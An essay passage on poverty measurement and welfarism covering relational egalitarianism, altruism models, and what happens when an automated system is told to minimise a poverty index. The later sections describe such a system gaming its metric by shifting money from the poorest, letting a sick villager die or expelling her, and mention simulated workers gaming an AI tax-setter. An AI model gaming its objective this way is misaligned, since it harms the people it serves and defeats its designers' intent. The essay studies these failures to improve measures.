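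Suppose the richest villager owns the house where the poorest villager lives, and can evict her whenever he likes. She flatters him, mends his roof for free and steps off the path when he walks by. Her neighbours look down on her for her shabby clothes. Relational egalitarians object to his power over her and to her neighbours' contempt. Her low income helps explain both but is distinct from them. A law against eviction could free her from his power without raising her income, and a gift from him could raise her income but make her more dependent on him. If every villager had 40, they would all be poor, but none would have to flatter a neighbour for a place to live.

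For relational egalitarians, poverty is bad mainly because it exposes people to domination and stigma. But if we define poverty partly as being unable to take part in community life without shame, then some of what they object to is part of poverty itself.

We could also count domination and stigma as part of low welfare. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit points out that we may think it bad for people to be servile even if they don't mind and feel no worse. If welfare is a list of goods, the list could include not being servile. But someone could think equal relations are valuable in themselves, not only good for the people who have them. Parfit says neither claim would show that inequality is bad in itself, since what is bad is one of its effects.

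O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible kinds of egalitarianism don't fit neatly into Parfit's two categories, telic and deontic. Relational egalitarianism may be an example. Unlike many deontic views, it gives grounds for objecting to a hierarchy that nobody created on purpose, but it gives none for objecting to inequality between two halves of the world that have never met.

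To see whether the objection to domination is about welfare, suppose the poorest villager has such good health and close friends that her life as a whole goes as well as anyone's. Her landlord can still evict her, and she still steps off the path. Many people would think something was wrong, and she would have a complaint even though her life was going well. This is a better argument against welfarism than the village with free food, where it isn't clear that anyone has a complaint. But it supports a concern with domination rather than with poverty or inequality in itself, because it would apply just as well to a rich courtier who had to flatter a king.

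Arneson (2014) says that social equality has "earned a halo", but that this does not show it is valuable in itself. He thinks relational egalitarians still need to explain which social inequalities are bad and why. Few people object to a teacher's authority over her pupils, for instance. The landlord's power seems different because nothing limits how he uses it, so relational egalitarians may do better to object to unchecked power than to social inequality in general.

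According to a review of *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt distinguishes between someone who objects to having less and someone who objects because having less suggests that others have not treated him with respect. He takes the complaint about respect seriously, but thinks it has nothing to do with equality as such.

### The value of a whole

There is also a more general argument that a society can be better or worse than the lives in it. In *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) claimed that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, although consciousness alone has little, and so does a beautiful object that nobody is aware of. He called such wholes organic.

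A village could be an organic whole. If wᵢ is the welfare of person i, the value of the village would be:

V = Σ wᵢ + E

E is whatever value the village has because of how its members' lives relate to one another. Someone might think E is negative when a rich person lives beside a poor one, even if neither life is worse for it. This would also explain how poverty could have intrinsic disvalue in the strict sense while depending on a relation, since the relation between rich and poor is internal to the village, though not to either person.

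Moore's principle allows E to be negative but gives no reason to think it is. Someone who found poor villages charming could use it to argue that E is positive. The principle also applies to individual lives. A life that begins in poverty and ends in comfort might be better than one with the same years in reverse order, but a welfarist could accept this as a fact about the person's welfare. So Moore answers people who think the value of a society has to be a sum, but someone who holds that poverty is bad in itself still has to argue from examples.

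*What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) draws a similar distinction in economics, between "personalist" welfare functions, which combine the welfare of individuals, and those that judge a society as a whole. Manski prefers "personalist" to Sen's "welfarist" because economists also talk about social welfare. A function in which E depends on poverty would not be personalist. Manski reports that economists have mostly studied personalist functions, and he does the same.

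He criticises moral philosophers for deciding what a society should value whether or not its members agree. A planner who subtracts points for poverty on her own authority is open to this criticism, but so is one who only adds up welfare, since the villagers may not agree with that either. Manski makes a similar complaint about economists.

Manski also complains that philosophers often treat a policy as either just or unjust. Parfit's egalitarians instead weigh equality against welfare, but they can't say exactly how much weight equality should have. Parfit compares a world where everyone has 150 with one where half the people have 200 and the other half have a lower number, N. He thinks that if N is between about 120 and 150, there may be no answer to which is better. A utility function has to rank the two worlds, so a planner who uses one will sometimes have to choose a weight for equality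 that her moral view does not specify.

### Many values

Some people reject welfarism because they doubt that everything we care about comes down to one thing. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in the essay *Fake Utility Functions*, against people who think that a superintelligent AI would need only one simple goal, such as increasing complexity. When he asks them about a mother's love for her children, they reply that the AI would encourage it because families are complex. Yudkowsky argues that if they valued only complexity, they would defend a mother's love by showing that it increases complexity. Instead, they defend complexity on the grounds that it leads to love, which he thinks reveals that they value love.

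This test applies to both sides of the argument about poverty. A welfarist who recommends her theory because it would reduce poverty may care about poverty more than she admits. To be consistent, she has to say that reducing poverty would be pointless if it did not improve anyone's life, and many welfarists do say this. Someone who claims that poverty is bad in itself, but defends the claim by describing hungry children, may care about the children's hunger rather than poverty itself.

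Yudkowsky concludes that humans have many values and that we can't derive them all from one. For example, a mother doesn't love her daughter because she has worked out that love serves some other purpose. A utility function can have any number of terms, so a planner can include all of these values.

But even if we have many final values, avoiding poverty need not be one of them. Our final values might include health, friendship, knowledge and freedom from humiliation, and poverty could threaten all four without being bad in itself. The more final values poverty threatens, the easier it is to explain why nearly everyone objects to it without assuming that they object to it for its own sake. If welfare is a list of goods, many of these values could also be parts of welfare, so a welfarist can agree that human values are complex. Yudkowsky is also describing what people do value, which may differ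 from what they ought to value. To show that avoiding poverty is a final value, someone would have to find a case in which poverty damages nothing else we care about and we still think it bad. The village with free food is meant to be such a case, but people who prefer the village without poverty may be thinking of independence or respect.

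## Can poverty enter through what individuals care about?

A planner can also leave the judgement about poverty to the villagers. A welfarist counts any distress that the richest villager feels at her neighbours' poverty. Suppose each poor neighbour lowers her welfare by 0.1 units. With three poor neighbours, her welfare is 5.70 − 0.30 = 5.40, and the village's total falls from 23.0 to 22.7. A planner who simply adds up welfare then has a further reason to reduce poverty, even without a separate term for it.

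Poverty can count in this way even when it does the poor no harm, as in the village with free food. If the richest villager minds the low incomes themselves, she is worse off there than she would be if nobody were poor. A welfarist can therefore prefer the village without poverty, but for her sake, not that of the three poor villagers. Manski makes the formal point that a planner's function can depend on individuals' utilities alone even when those utilities depend on something other than anyone's utility.

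### Mutt and Jeff

Economists first worked out this idea in detail to explain why the rich might want to pay taxes that help the poor. In *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, Hochman and Rodgers (1969) objected to the usual view that redistribution does not benefit the people who pay for it. If that were true, they wrote, government transfers would be "legalized Robin Hood activity" and private charity would be irrational.

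Their example has two people. Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt's utility rises with Jeff's income as well as his own. Mutt will want to give Jeff money until another dollar for Jeff is worth no more to him than a dollar spent on himself. To put numbers on this, suppose Mutt's utility is:

ln(Mutt's income) + k × ln(Jeff's income)

If k is 0.5, Mutt's preferred transfer is $1,333, and any transfer up to about $2,820 leaves both men better off than no transfer. If k is 0.2, Mutt still cares about Jeff, but at their present incomes a dollar for Jeff is worth only two-thirds as much to Mutt as a dollar for himself, so no transfer can help Jeff without hurting Mutt. Hochman and Rodgers therefore say that concern for the poor is necessary but not sufficient for a transfer that benefits both.

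This argument doesn't require anyone to compare Mutt's welfare with Jeff's, because both men gain. It also makes the Pareto principle a reason to reduce poverty, though the same principle was a problem for the planner who subtracted 5 for each poor person. But the size of the transfer depends entirely on Mutt. If he were indifferent to Jeff, leaving Jeff with $3,000 would be Pareto optimal, and so would leaving him with $300. A planner who added up the logarithms of their incomes would want to divide the money equally no matter how callous Mutt was.

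With only one Mutt and one Jeff, we might expect Mutt to give the money without any government. With many Mutts, each would like the others to pay. Suppose 100 taxpayers would each give up 2 cents for a poor man to have another dollar. None of them will give him a dollar alone, since it would cost the giver a dollar and bring him 2 cents' worth of satisfaction. But if a tax takes $1 from each, the poor man receives $100, which each taxpayer values at $2.

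Thurow (1971), in *The Income Distribution as a Pure Public Good*, extended this reasoning from the incomes of the poor to the whole distribution. A public good, such as clean air, is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Everyone in a society lives with the same distribution of income, so anyone who pays to improve it benefits others who paid nothing. Thurow thought people might care about the distribution because it affects crime and political stability, or because they have a taste for a certain kind of society, as they might for paintings. They mind poverty for its effects in the first case and for its own sake in the second, but either way they have the same reason to support the tax.

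Even a very slight concern for strangers can make rich people better off under a tax that helps the poor, if enough of them pay it. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, imagines people who give the well-being of strangers only 0.00001 times the weight of their own. If a dollar does 100 times as much for a poor person as for a rich one, taxing little more than a thousand rich people and giving the money to the poor would make all of those taxed better off by their own standards. But these taxpayers care about strangers' well-being, and would not mind poverty that did no harm.

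The existence of welfare programmes doesn't show that the rich care about poverty in either way. Poor people vote too, and a later chapter by Hochman and Rodgers reports the criticism that transfers may reflect their recipients' political power. Evidence of what people care about has to come from situations in which nobody can outvote them.

### Minding the gap

Economists have often looked for such evidence in experiments where people divide money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people reject small ones.

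Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about equity as well as money. For two people, i and j, who receive xᵢ and xⱼ, their formula is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Collins explains in *Distribution* that the three terms represent a person's own outcome, her dislike of having less than the other person and her dislike of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that αᵢ is at least as large as βᵢ, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that βᵢ is less than 1, so that nobody would burn her own money just to reduce her lead.

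Take the villagers with 90 and 60, and suppose that each has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. (The formula uses money itself, not its logarithm.)

| | No change | The richer gives 10 to the poorer | The richer loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 90 and 60 | 80 and 70 | 80 and 60 |
| Richer villager's utility | 90 − 0.25 × 30 = 82.5 | 80 − 0.25 × 10 = 77.5 | 80 − 0.25 × 20 = 75 |
| Poorer villager's utility | 60 − 0.5 × 30 = 45 | 70 − 0.5 × 10 = 65 | 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 50 |
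| Sum | 127.5 | 142.5 | 125 |

The gift leaves the two villagers' total money unchanged but raises the sum of their utilities by 15. Boskin and Sheshinski reached a similar conclusion about taxes in *Optimal Income Redistribution When Individual Welfare Depends Upon Relative Income* (1978), where people's concern with relative income gives the planner another reason to redistribute. The richer villager would still not make the gift voluntarily. Each unit she gives away narrows the gap by two, so she would give only if her β were above 0.5.

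Fehr and Schmidt's formula includes inequality but not poverty. If both villagers had 40, both would be poor, but there would be no gap to lower their utilities. If one had 300 and the other 150, the gap would lower both utilities even though neither villager was poor. The utility function of someone who objects to poverty itself needs a different term, such as the penalty for each poor neighbour.

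The formula may not describe people's objection to inequality correctly. In *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argue that people are troubled by unfairness rather than inequality itself. Players in a laboratory have usually done nothing to deserve different amounts, so an equal split is also the fair one, and the experiments can't show whether players want equality or fairness. In experiments that separate the two, children asked to reward two boys for cleaning their room throw away a spare eraser so that neither boy gets more. If they learn that one boy did more of the work, they give him the spare eraser.

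If Starmans and her colleagues are right, people's utilities depend on how a gap came about as well as on its size. Their concern about poverty may also depend on its cause. The richest villager might mind poverty caused by a drought but not poverty she blames on laziness. A planner who added up the villagers' utilities would then give less weight to the poverty she blames on laziness, even if she was wrong about who was lazy.

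### Caring about the poor or about giving

A person who gives to the poor may want them to have more, or may want to be someone who gives. The economist James Andreoni called the second motive "warm glow". *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) lists it with guilt, sympathy and social pressure as a possible reason for donating. The difference matters greatly to a planner, because a donor who feels only warm glow gains nothing when someone else relieves poverty, and would lose an opportunity to enjoy giving if poverty ended.

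To tell the motives apart, economists ask what happens when the government taxes a donor and gives the money to her favourite charity. If she cares only about what the charity achieves, she will reduce her donation by exactly the amount of the tax, because a dollar does the same good whoever gives it. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she also enjoys giving, she will reduce her donation by less.

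Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, tested this with 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The student received some money and could spend any part of it on books for the child, which the Red Cross would deliver. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, and the students knew that nobody else would provide books. Each student made six anonymous decisions with different amounts of money, and the researchers carried out one at random. The average gift was $20.82.

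| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Fall in the student's gift per dollar moved |
|---|---|---|
| rises from $4 to $10 | falls from $46 to $40 | 97 cents |
| rises from $28 to $34 | falls from $46 to $40 | 82 cents |

The first result is close to what we would expect if donors cared only about the child. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could not rule out complete crowding out in that case, but they could in the second. They explain the difference with a model in which donors both care about the child and enjoy giving. As the child gets more books, another book matters less, so the enjoyment of giving becomes a larger part of the reason to give. The evidence that crowding out declined is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but a researcher who had measured it only at the lower level would have found no sign of warm glow.

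They also estimated how much weight the students gave to each motive, using this utility function:

U = (1 − a − b) ln x + a ln G + b ln g

Here x is what the student keeps, G is the total spent on the child's books and g is the student's own gift. The best estimates for the group were 0.594 for a and 0.021 for b, so warm glow made up about 3% of the combined weight on giving. Estimated one at a time, 37 students cared only about the child's books, 33 had both motives and 8 felt only warm glow. (The other seven gave everything, or nothing, too often for an estimate.)

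This is good evidence that many people care about what others have, at least when the person in need is a child and nobody else will help. It is weaker evidence about ordinary charity. The same estimates imply that once others had given more than about $62, a student with $40 would have only warm glow as a reason to give another dollar, and most large charities receive far more than that from other people.

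The experiment also doesn't show why the students wanted the child to have books. They may have wanted the child to feel better, or they may have thought it wrong for a child to have nothing. Hochman and Rodgers also leave open what Mutt cares about, since they use Jeff's income for simplicity and note that his wealth or consumption could matter instead. To find out whether donors mind poverty for itself, researchers would have to offer them a chance to raise someone's income without improving that person's life, and few donors would probably pay much for that.

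### Counting the same concern twice

If the villagers' utilities already include a concern about poverty, a planner who adds her own poverty term may count that concern twice. Suppose the two villagers who aren't poor each lose 0.1 for every poor neighbour. The planner can afford either a grant of 10 to the villager with 90, which lifts her to the poverty line, or a clinic, which adds 0.4 to total welfare and changes no one's income. The planner has noticed that the village dislikes poverty, so she subtracts another 0.2 for each poor person.

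| | Grant | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gain to those who benefit | 0.105 | 0.4 |
| Gain to the two who mind poverty | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total gain in the villagers' utilities | 0.305 | 0.4 |
| Planner's own poverty term | 0.2 | 0 |
| Planner's score | 0.505 | 0.4 |

The clinic does better on the villagers' utilities, even with their dislike of poverty included, but the planner chooses the grant. Her extra term is a mistake if she meant it to represent what the villagers care about. If she meant it to represent her own conviction that poverty is bad whether or not anyone minds it, the term is not a mistake, but she is no longer a welfarist and needs arguments for a non-welfarist view.

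A subtler kind of double counting remains even if the planner adds nothing. Suppose two villagers are equally poor. One has three neighbours who love her, and each of them gains 0.2 units of welfare for every unit she gains. The other has no friends. A one-unit gain for the popular villager raises total welfare by 1.6 units, compared with 1 for the friendless villager. The planner would therefore rather give the popular villager 0.7 units than give the friendless villager 1, which seems unfair to someone who is already alone.

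The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what one enjoys or has, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a theatre and a swimming pool, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from those of her admirers. Dworkin thought this corrupts the utilitarian promise to count everybody equally. He objected to counting kind external preferences as well as racist ones.

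### Whose concerns should count?

John Harsanyi would exclude fewer preferences than Dworkin. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he rejected those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. He would still count a spiteful villager's wish for food, but not her wish for her neighbour to go without.

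The Fehr–Schmidt villagers show why a planner might want such a rule. If the poorer villager minds being behind more, with an α of 0.9 instead of 0.5, her utility is 33 when she has 60 and her neighbour has 90. When her neighbour loses 10, her utility rises to 42 and the neighbour's falls from 82.5 to 75, so the sum rises from 115.5 to 117. A planner who added up these utilities would destroy the neighbour's money if there were no better way to close the gap. The poorer villager gains from this, so it differs from the levelling down that troubled Parfit, in which nobody gains. Harsanyi would discount her gain if it came from envy, though it would be hard to tell whether she envied her neighbour or sincerely objected to unfairness.

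Harsanyi's rule would count the richer villagers' compassion in favor of the grant. Dworkin's would exclude it, leaving the grant with a gain of 0.105, so that poverty mattered only through the lives of the poor themselves. But concern for others does not always favor the poor. *Distribution of Wealth and Interdependent Preferences* (2008) models two workers, one of whom gains or loses utility from the other's leisure. Such a preference can cancel the case for transferring wealth to the worker with low wages, and may even require her to be poorer by every objective measure.

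Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who says that economists usually ignore altruism and jealousy so that what people receive won't depend on who happens to feel benevolent or malevolent. Manski thinks economists should stop doing this. He argues that the concept of utility doesn't restrict what people may care about, and that a planner who assumes they care only about themselves has replaced their values with a convenient fiction. He also quotes Fehr and Charness, who ask what has become of economists' respect for individual preferences if they compute the best policy for selfish people when the actual people are not selfish.

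Manski's proposal is to write each person's utility as the sum of two parts, one for what she chooses or receives herself and one for the distribution of opportunities in the whole population. A utilitarian planner then maximises the average of both. He illustrates this with a new medical treatment that the planner offers to a randomly chosen fraction f of the population. People may like more of the population to have the treatment, and may also dislike it when some have the opportunity and others do not. If we write h for the average health gain among those offered the treatment, p for the average weight on wider access and e for the average weight on equality, the planner's gain from offering it is:

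hf + pf − ef(1 − f)

The last term is zero if everybody or nobody has access and largest when half do. Suppose h is 0.2, p is 0.1 and e is 1. If there is enough medicine for 80% of people, treating them all adds 0.08 to average utility. If there is enough for only 60%, treating them reduces average utility by 0.06, and the best policy is to treat nobody. A planner who respects these preferences leaves people ill who could have recovered, purely because the population dislikes unequal access. People with such strong feelings about equality may be rare, but a planner using Manski's method would not overrule them.

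It also would not exclude people who want more inequality or favour discrimination, whose preferences Manski expressly allows into the general framework. He admits that economists know little about people's actual preferences, and suggests that for now they test how much the best policy changes under different assumptions about them. He also concedes that somebody outside the population has to decide how to combine everyone's preferences. If a planner must make that decision anyway, it is hard to see why she may not also follow Harsanyi and leave out malicious preferences.

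Manski's argument is stronger if the planner's function is meant to represent what the population wants. A villager's wish for poverty to end should then count as much as another's wish for a festival. If the function is meant to measure how well people's lives go, many of the preferences he would include don't belong in it. Someone may want poverty to end in a country she will never visit. If it ends and she never hears of it, her preference is satisfied, but it would be odd to say her own life has improved, unless welfare consists in getting what one wants.

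A planner who counts only people's welfare should include the distress that poverty causes onlookers, but she could relieve that distress without helping anyone poor. If a rich villager is upset only by the sight of her neighbours' shacks, hiding them behind a high wall would relieve her distress as much as ending poverty would, and might cost less.

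## What happens when a system is told to minimise poverty?

A system told to minimise poverty will minimise whatever number its designers use to measure it. Under some measures, it would help people just below the poverty line and neglect the poorest. Under all the common measures, its score could improve when the poorest person dies. A system told to maximise welfare can fail in similar ways. Research on taxes and cash transfers suggests that the two goals favour different policies, though how different depends on the measure of poverty and on how much priority the planner gives to the worse-off.

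### Ten units to spend

Suppose the village lets a computer system decide who receives aid and tells it to lower a poverty index as much as possible. The system has 10 units to give to one person.

| Who receives 10 | Headcount ratio | Gap index | Squared-gap index | Gain in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.106 | 0 |
| The villager with 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.084 | 0.22 |
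| The villager with 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.15 |
| The villager with 90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.11 |

As before, a system minimising the number of poor people gives the money to the villager with 90, while the gap index falls by the same amount whichever of the three gets it. A system minimising the squared-gap index gives the money to the villager with 40.

A system minimising the headcount ratio can lower it without a budget, by taking 10 from the poorest villager, who has 40, and giving it to the villager with 90. The headcount ratio falls to 0.4, although total welfare falls by 0.18 and the squared-gap index rises to 0.13.

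In 1990 the economists François Bourguignon and Gary Fields worked out how to divide a fixed budget to reduce each kind of index as much as possible. To minimise the headcount, one starts with the least poor and works down until the money runs out. To minimise the squared gaps, one starts with the poorest person, raises her to the level of the next poorest, and then raises both together. With a budget of 50, the first method lifts the villagers with 60 and 90 to the line and gives the poorest nothing. The second gives 35 to the poorest and 15 to the next poorest, so that both have 75. They later considered measures that add a fixed penalty for being poor at all, like the planner who subtracted 5 for each poor person. With such a measure, the best plan can be to help both the poorest and the least poor.

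A planner who maximised the sum of the villagers' logarithms would divide the 50 exactly as the squared-gap system does, but the two would differ on where to get the money. Ending poverty in the village takes 110 units. The squared-gap system ranks taking all of it from the villager with 300 equally with taking 50 from the villager with 150 and 60 from the richest, because nobody is poor afterwards in either case. The planner would prefer the first tax, which lowers welfare by 0.46 units, to the second, which lowers it by 0.63. She would also keep moving money from the richest villager after poverty had ended, while the system would stop.

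The headcount's failure is an example of Goodhart's law, now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. If nobody is aiming at the headcount ratio, a fall in it is fairly good evidence that the poor are doing better, because most things that lift people over the poverty line, such as a good harvest, also help those further down. A fall is much weaker evidence if a system is aiming at the ratio, because the system will look for every way of lowering it, including ways that do nothing for people further down.

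The squared-gap index is harder to game by moving money around, but it still depends only on income. In the village where three people have low incomes and free food, a system could reduce measured poverty by closing the kitchen and giving them the money it saved. But if the kitchen had been buying food cheaply in bulk, the cash would buy less than the meals had provided, and the three would be worse off.

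### When the poorest villager dies

If the villager with 40 dies, two of the remaining four people are poor. The headcount ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap index from 0.22 to 0.125 and the squared-gap index from 0.106 to 0.0425. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) call this a "glaring paradox", and later writers call it the mortality paradox.

A system can exploit this without killing anyone. Suppose the poorest villager has malaria and will die without treatment that costs 10. If the system pays for the treatment, all three indices stay the same. If it gives the 10 to the villager with 60 instead, the poorest villager dies and the squared-gap index falls to 0.025. A system minimising that index would therefore let her die, even though the index seemed to favour the poorest.

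The paradox also distorts our judgement of policies that save lives. Time (2026) reported a study in rural Kenya in which infant deaths fell by 48% among households that received cash from the charity GiveDirectly. If a baby survives in a poor household and nothing else changes, there is one more poor person. In the village, that would raise the headcount ratio from 0.60 to 0.67.

A poor person's death does not always lower every index. If the villager with 90 dies, the headcount ratio still falls to 0.5, but the gap index rises to 0.25 and the squared-gap index to 0.13, because her shortfall was smaller than the village average. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, make this point about the whole Foster, Greer and Thorbecke family of indices. They used data on old people in 11 European countries to show that the size of the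 distortion depends on the index and on how strongly income affects survival.

Kanbur and Mukherjee's solution is to keep counting people who die too young. They choose a normal length of life, such as 80 years, and include everyone who would be alive today if they had lived that long. This requires an income for the dead, and the choice of income matters:

| How to count the poorest villager after her death | Headcount ratio | Gap index | Squared-gap index |
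|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her out | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.0425 |
| Give her an income of 40 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.106 |
| Give her an income of 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.234 |

If the index still counts her at her old income after she dies, her death doesn't change measured poverty, so the system would gain nothing from it and spend nothing to prevent it. If the index counts her at a lower income, her death raises measured poverty. Kanbur and Mukherjee allow any positive income up to what she had when alive, and use zero as a limiting case.

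They also give a version that requires only incomes and lengths of life. Suppose incomes never change, and each person who dies is replaced by one person with the same income. If people with income yᵢ live for lᵢ years and a normal life is L years, each living person at that income represents L/lᵢ people, rounded up, who would be alive if nobody died early. The index becomes:

P = (1/N) Σ ⌈L/lᵢ⌉ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α, adding over the poor only

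The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and N is the total number of people, including those who died early. If the three poor villagers live to 40 and the other two to 80, each poor villager counts twice, so N is 8. The headcount ratio then rises from 0.6 to 6/8 = 0.75, and the gap index rises from 0.22 to 0.275.

We cannot determine the length of a normal life, L, from the data. Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that changing L from 80 to 70 could change which of two populations has more poverty. Suppose that 20% of people in one country are poor and live to 45, while 15% in another are poor and live to 35. For simplicity, count the income of the poor as exactly at the poverty line while they live and zero afterwards. If L is 80, the gap index is 8.75% in the first country and 8.4% in the second. If L is 70, it is 7.1% in the first and 7.5% in the second.

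Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2011), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, propose a less arbitrary income for the dead. They assign everyone who dies early, including people who were never poor, the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. In Belgian data on old people, counting those who died early at their former incomes raised poverty rates by about one percentage point, while using the indifference income raised them by six or seven. The second correction is larger because it treats every early death as a form of poverty. It also brings welfare into the measure, since we can't find the indifference income without asking how good a life has to be to be worth living.

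Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, count years instead of using fictitious incomes. They begin with Botswana, where extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000 while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6. They show that the natural measure, a weighted average of poverty and early death, can give the wrong answer. In their example, two people are born each year and nobody lives beyond two years. There are therefore always two newborns, who are not poor, and two people who are or would have been one year old.

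| The two one-year-olds | Poor, as a share of the living | Dead, as a share of everyone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One poor, one dead | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Both dead | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A system minimising this average would try to prevent the first death, but after that death it would do better if the second person died too. The inconsistency arises because the two shares have different denominators. Baland and colleagues therefore divide both by the same population, the living plus those who died too young:

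(number poor + γ × number who died too young) / (number living + number who died too young)

γ is the weight given to a year lost to early death relative to a year in poverty. They argue that it should be at least 1. If γ is 1, the poorest villager's death leaves the index at 3/5, and if γ is 2, it raises the index to 4/5. They also propose a second measure, which counts the years lost through the current year's deaths and is easier to calculate. In the developing world in 2015, 705 million people were poor and 402 million years of life were lost to early death. Leaving out those deaths therefore missed at least 36% of total deprivation. In 8% of the cases they examined, total deprivation in a country moved in the opposite direction to income poverty.

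These repairs remove the incentive to let poor people die, but a system could also lower the index by making them leave. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest counting a migrant as having an income exactly at the poverty line in the years she spends elsewhere. Under this rule, expelling the poorest villager would still lower the gap index, to 0.10, because she would be counted as having no shortfall. A designer would have to keep counting her at her old income or find out how she was living where she moved.

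### Targets for welfare

Average welfare, which a welfarist might propose as the target instead, has the same flaw. In the village it is 4.60, and it would rise to 4.83 if the poorest villager died. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that average utilitarianism can't avoid "recommending the death of all those below the social mean". This problem is broader than the one with poverty indices, since below-average villagers need not be poor.

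A system that maximised total welfare would keep the poorest villager alive, because her death lowers the total from 23.0 to 19.3. But it might also create as many people as possible. Twenty-four people with an income of 2.7 would have a welfare of about 1 each and a total of about 24, so the system would choose them over the five villagers. Derek Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant. The example depends on where we put the zero of the welfare scale, which made no difference while the population was fixed.

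Ines and Omar, the charity officers who disagreed about a newcomer, also disagree about what it means when the poorest villager dies. Ines counts the death as progress because her total shortfall falls from 110 to 50, while Omar counts it as a loss because his total of capped incomes falls from 390 to 350. But Omar would also welcome any number of newcomers with tiny incomes, since each one raises his total. The problem is therefore less the choice of poverty over welfare than the use of averages or totals designed for a fixed population.

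Measured welfare can also be gamed. A system that maximises how satisfied people say they are might teach the poor to expect less, which would produce the contented but exploited person whom Sen described. An income-based poverty index would at least still count her as poor.

### Taxing people out of poverty

Income is also easier to raise than welfare if people can be made to work more. In 1994 Ravi Kanbur, Michael Keen and Matti Tuomala studied which income tax a government should choose if its only aim was to minimise income poverty. In the standard theory, the government maximises a function of people's welfare, and the tax on an extra unit of earnings is never negative. Kanbur, Keen and Tuomala found that a government minimising poverty may want a negative rate for the lowest earners, provided that they work, adding to their earnings to encourage them to earn more.

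The reason is that a poverty index leaves out leisure, which people value. Suppose the villager with 60 could earn another 20 by working on Sundays. Losing her day of rest would lower her welfare by 0.4, and the extra earnings alone would raise it by only 0.29, so she stays at home. The government can either give her 10 outright or pay her a bonus of 10 if she works on Sundays.

| | Income | Shortfall | Change in her welfare |
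|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Gift of 10 | 70 | 30 | +0.154 |
| Bonus of 10 for working on Sundays | 90 | 10 | +0.005 |

She accepts the bonus because it leaves her very slightly better off than no help. A government minimising poverty prefers the bonus to the gift because it cuts her shortfall by 30 instead of 10, but the gift costs the same and is much better for her. Minimising poverty therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, and the case is realistic because many governments subsidise low earnings. A government may have other reasons to do so, for example if work leads to better jobs later, but those are benefits to her, which a welfarist can count.

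Researchers have also let AI systems design taxes, though the objective usually includes inequality instead of poverty. The best-known example is the AI Economist (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, while a second system set the tax rates. The workers and the tax-setter both learned by trial and error. The tax-setter's score was productivity (total income) multiplied by equality (one minus a rescaled Gini coefficient), which ranged from 0, if one person had everything, to 1, if everyone had the same amount.

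The researchers reported that the AI system's taxes scored 16% higher than the next best tax system, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The AI system set higher top rates and gave larger subsidies to people with low incomes. The simulated workers learned to game the taxes they faced, but the researchers reported that the AI system's taxes still performed well. When people recruited online replaced the simulated workers, the AI system's taxes did only about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity.

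Multiplying equality by productivity sounds like a neutral compromise, but it has definite consequences for each person. With n people, the product simplifies to:

equality × productivity = total income − (sum of all income gaps)/(n − 1)

The village scores 640 − 1,220/4 = 335. As long as the order of incomes stays the same, an extra unit of income raises the score by 2 if it goes to the poorest villager, by 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the next three, and by 0 for the richest. The score therefore favours the poor, although it contains no measure of poverty. But the richest villager could lose 150 of her 300 units without changing the score, even if nobody else gained. A tax-setter with this objective has no reason to avoid that loss except that the villager's income can pay for transfers. The score also leaves out the effort of earning, so it ignores leisure, as the poverty index does, even though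 the simulated workers disliked work.

### Who needs cash and who gains from it

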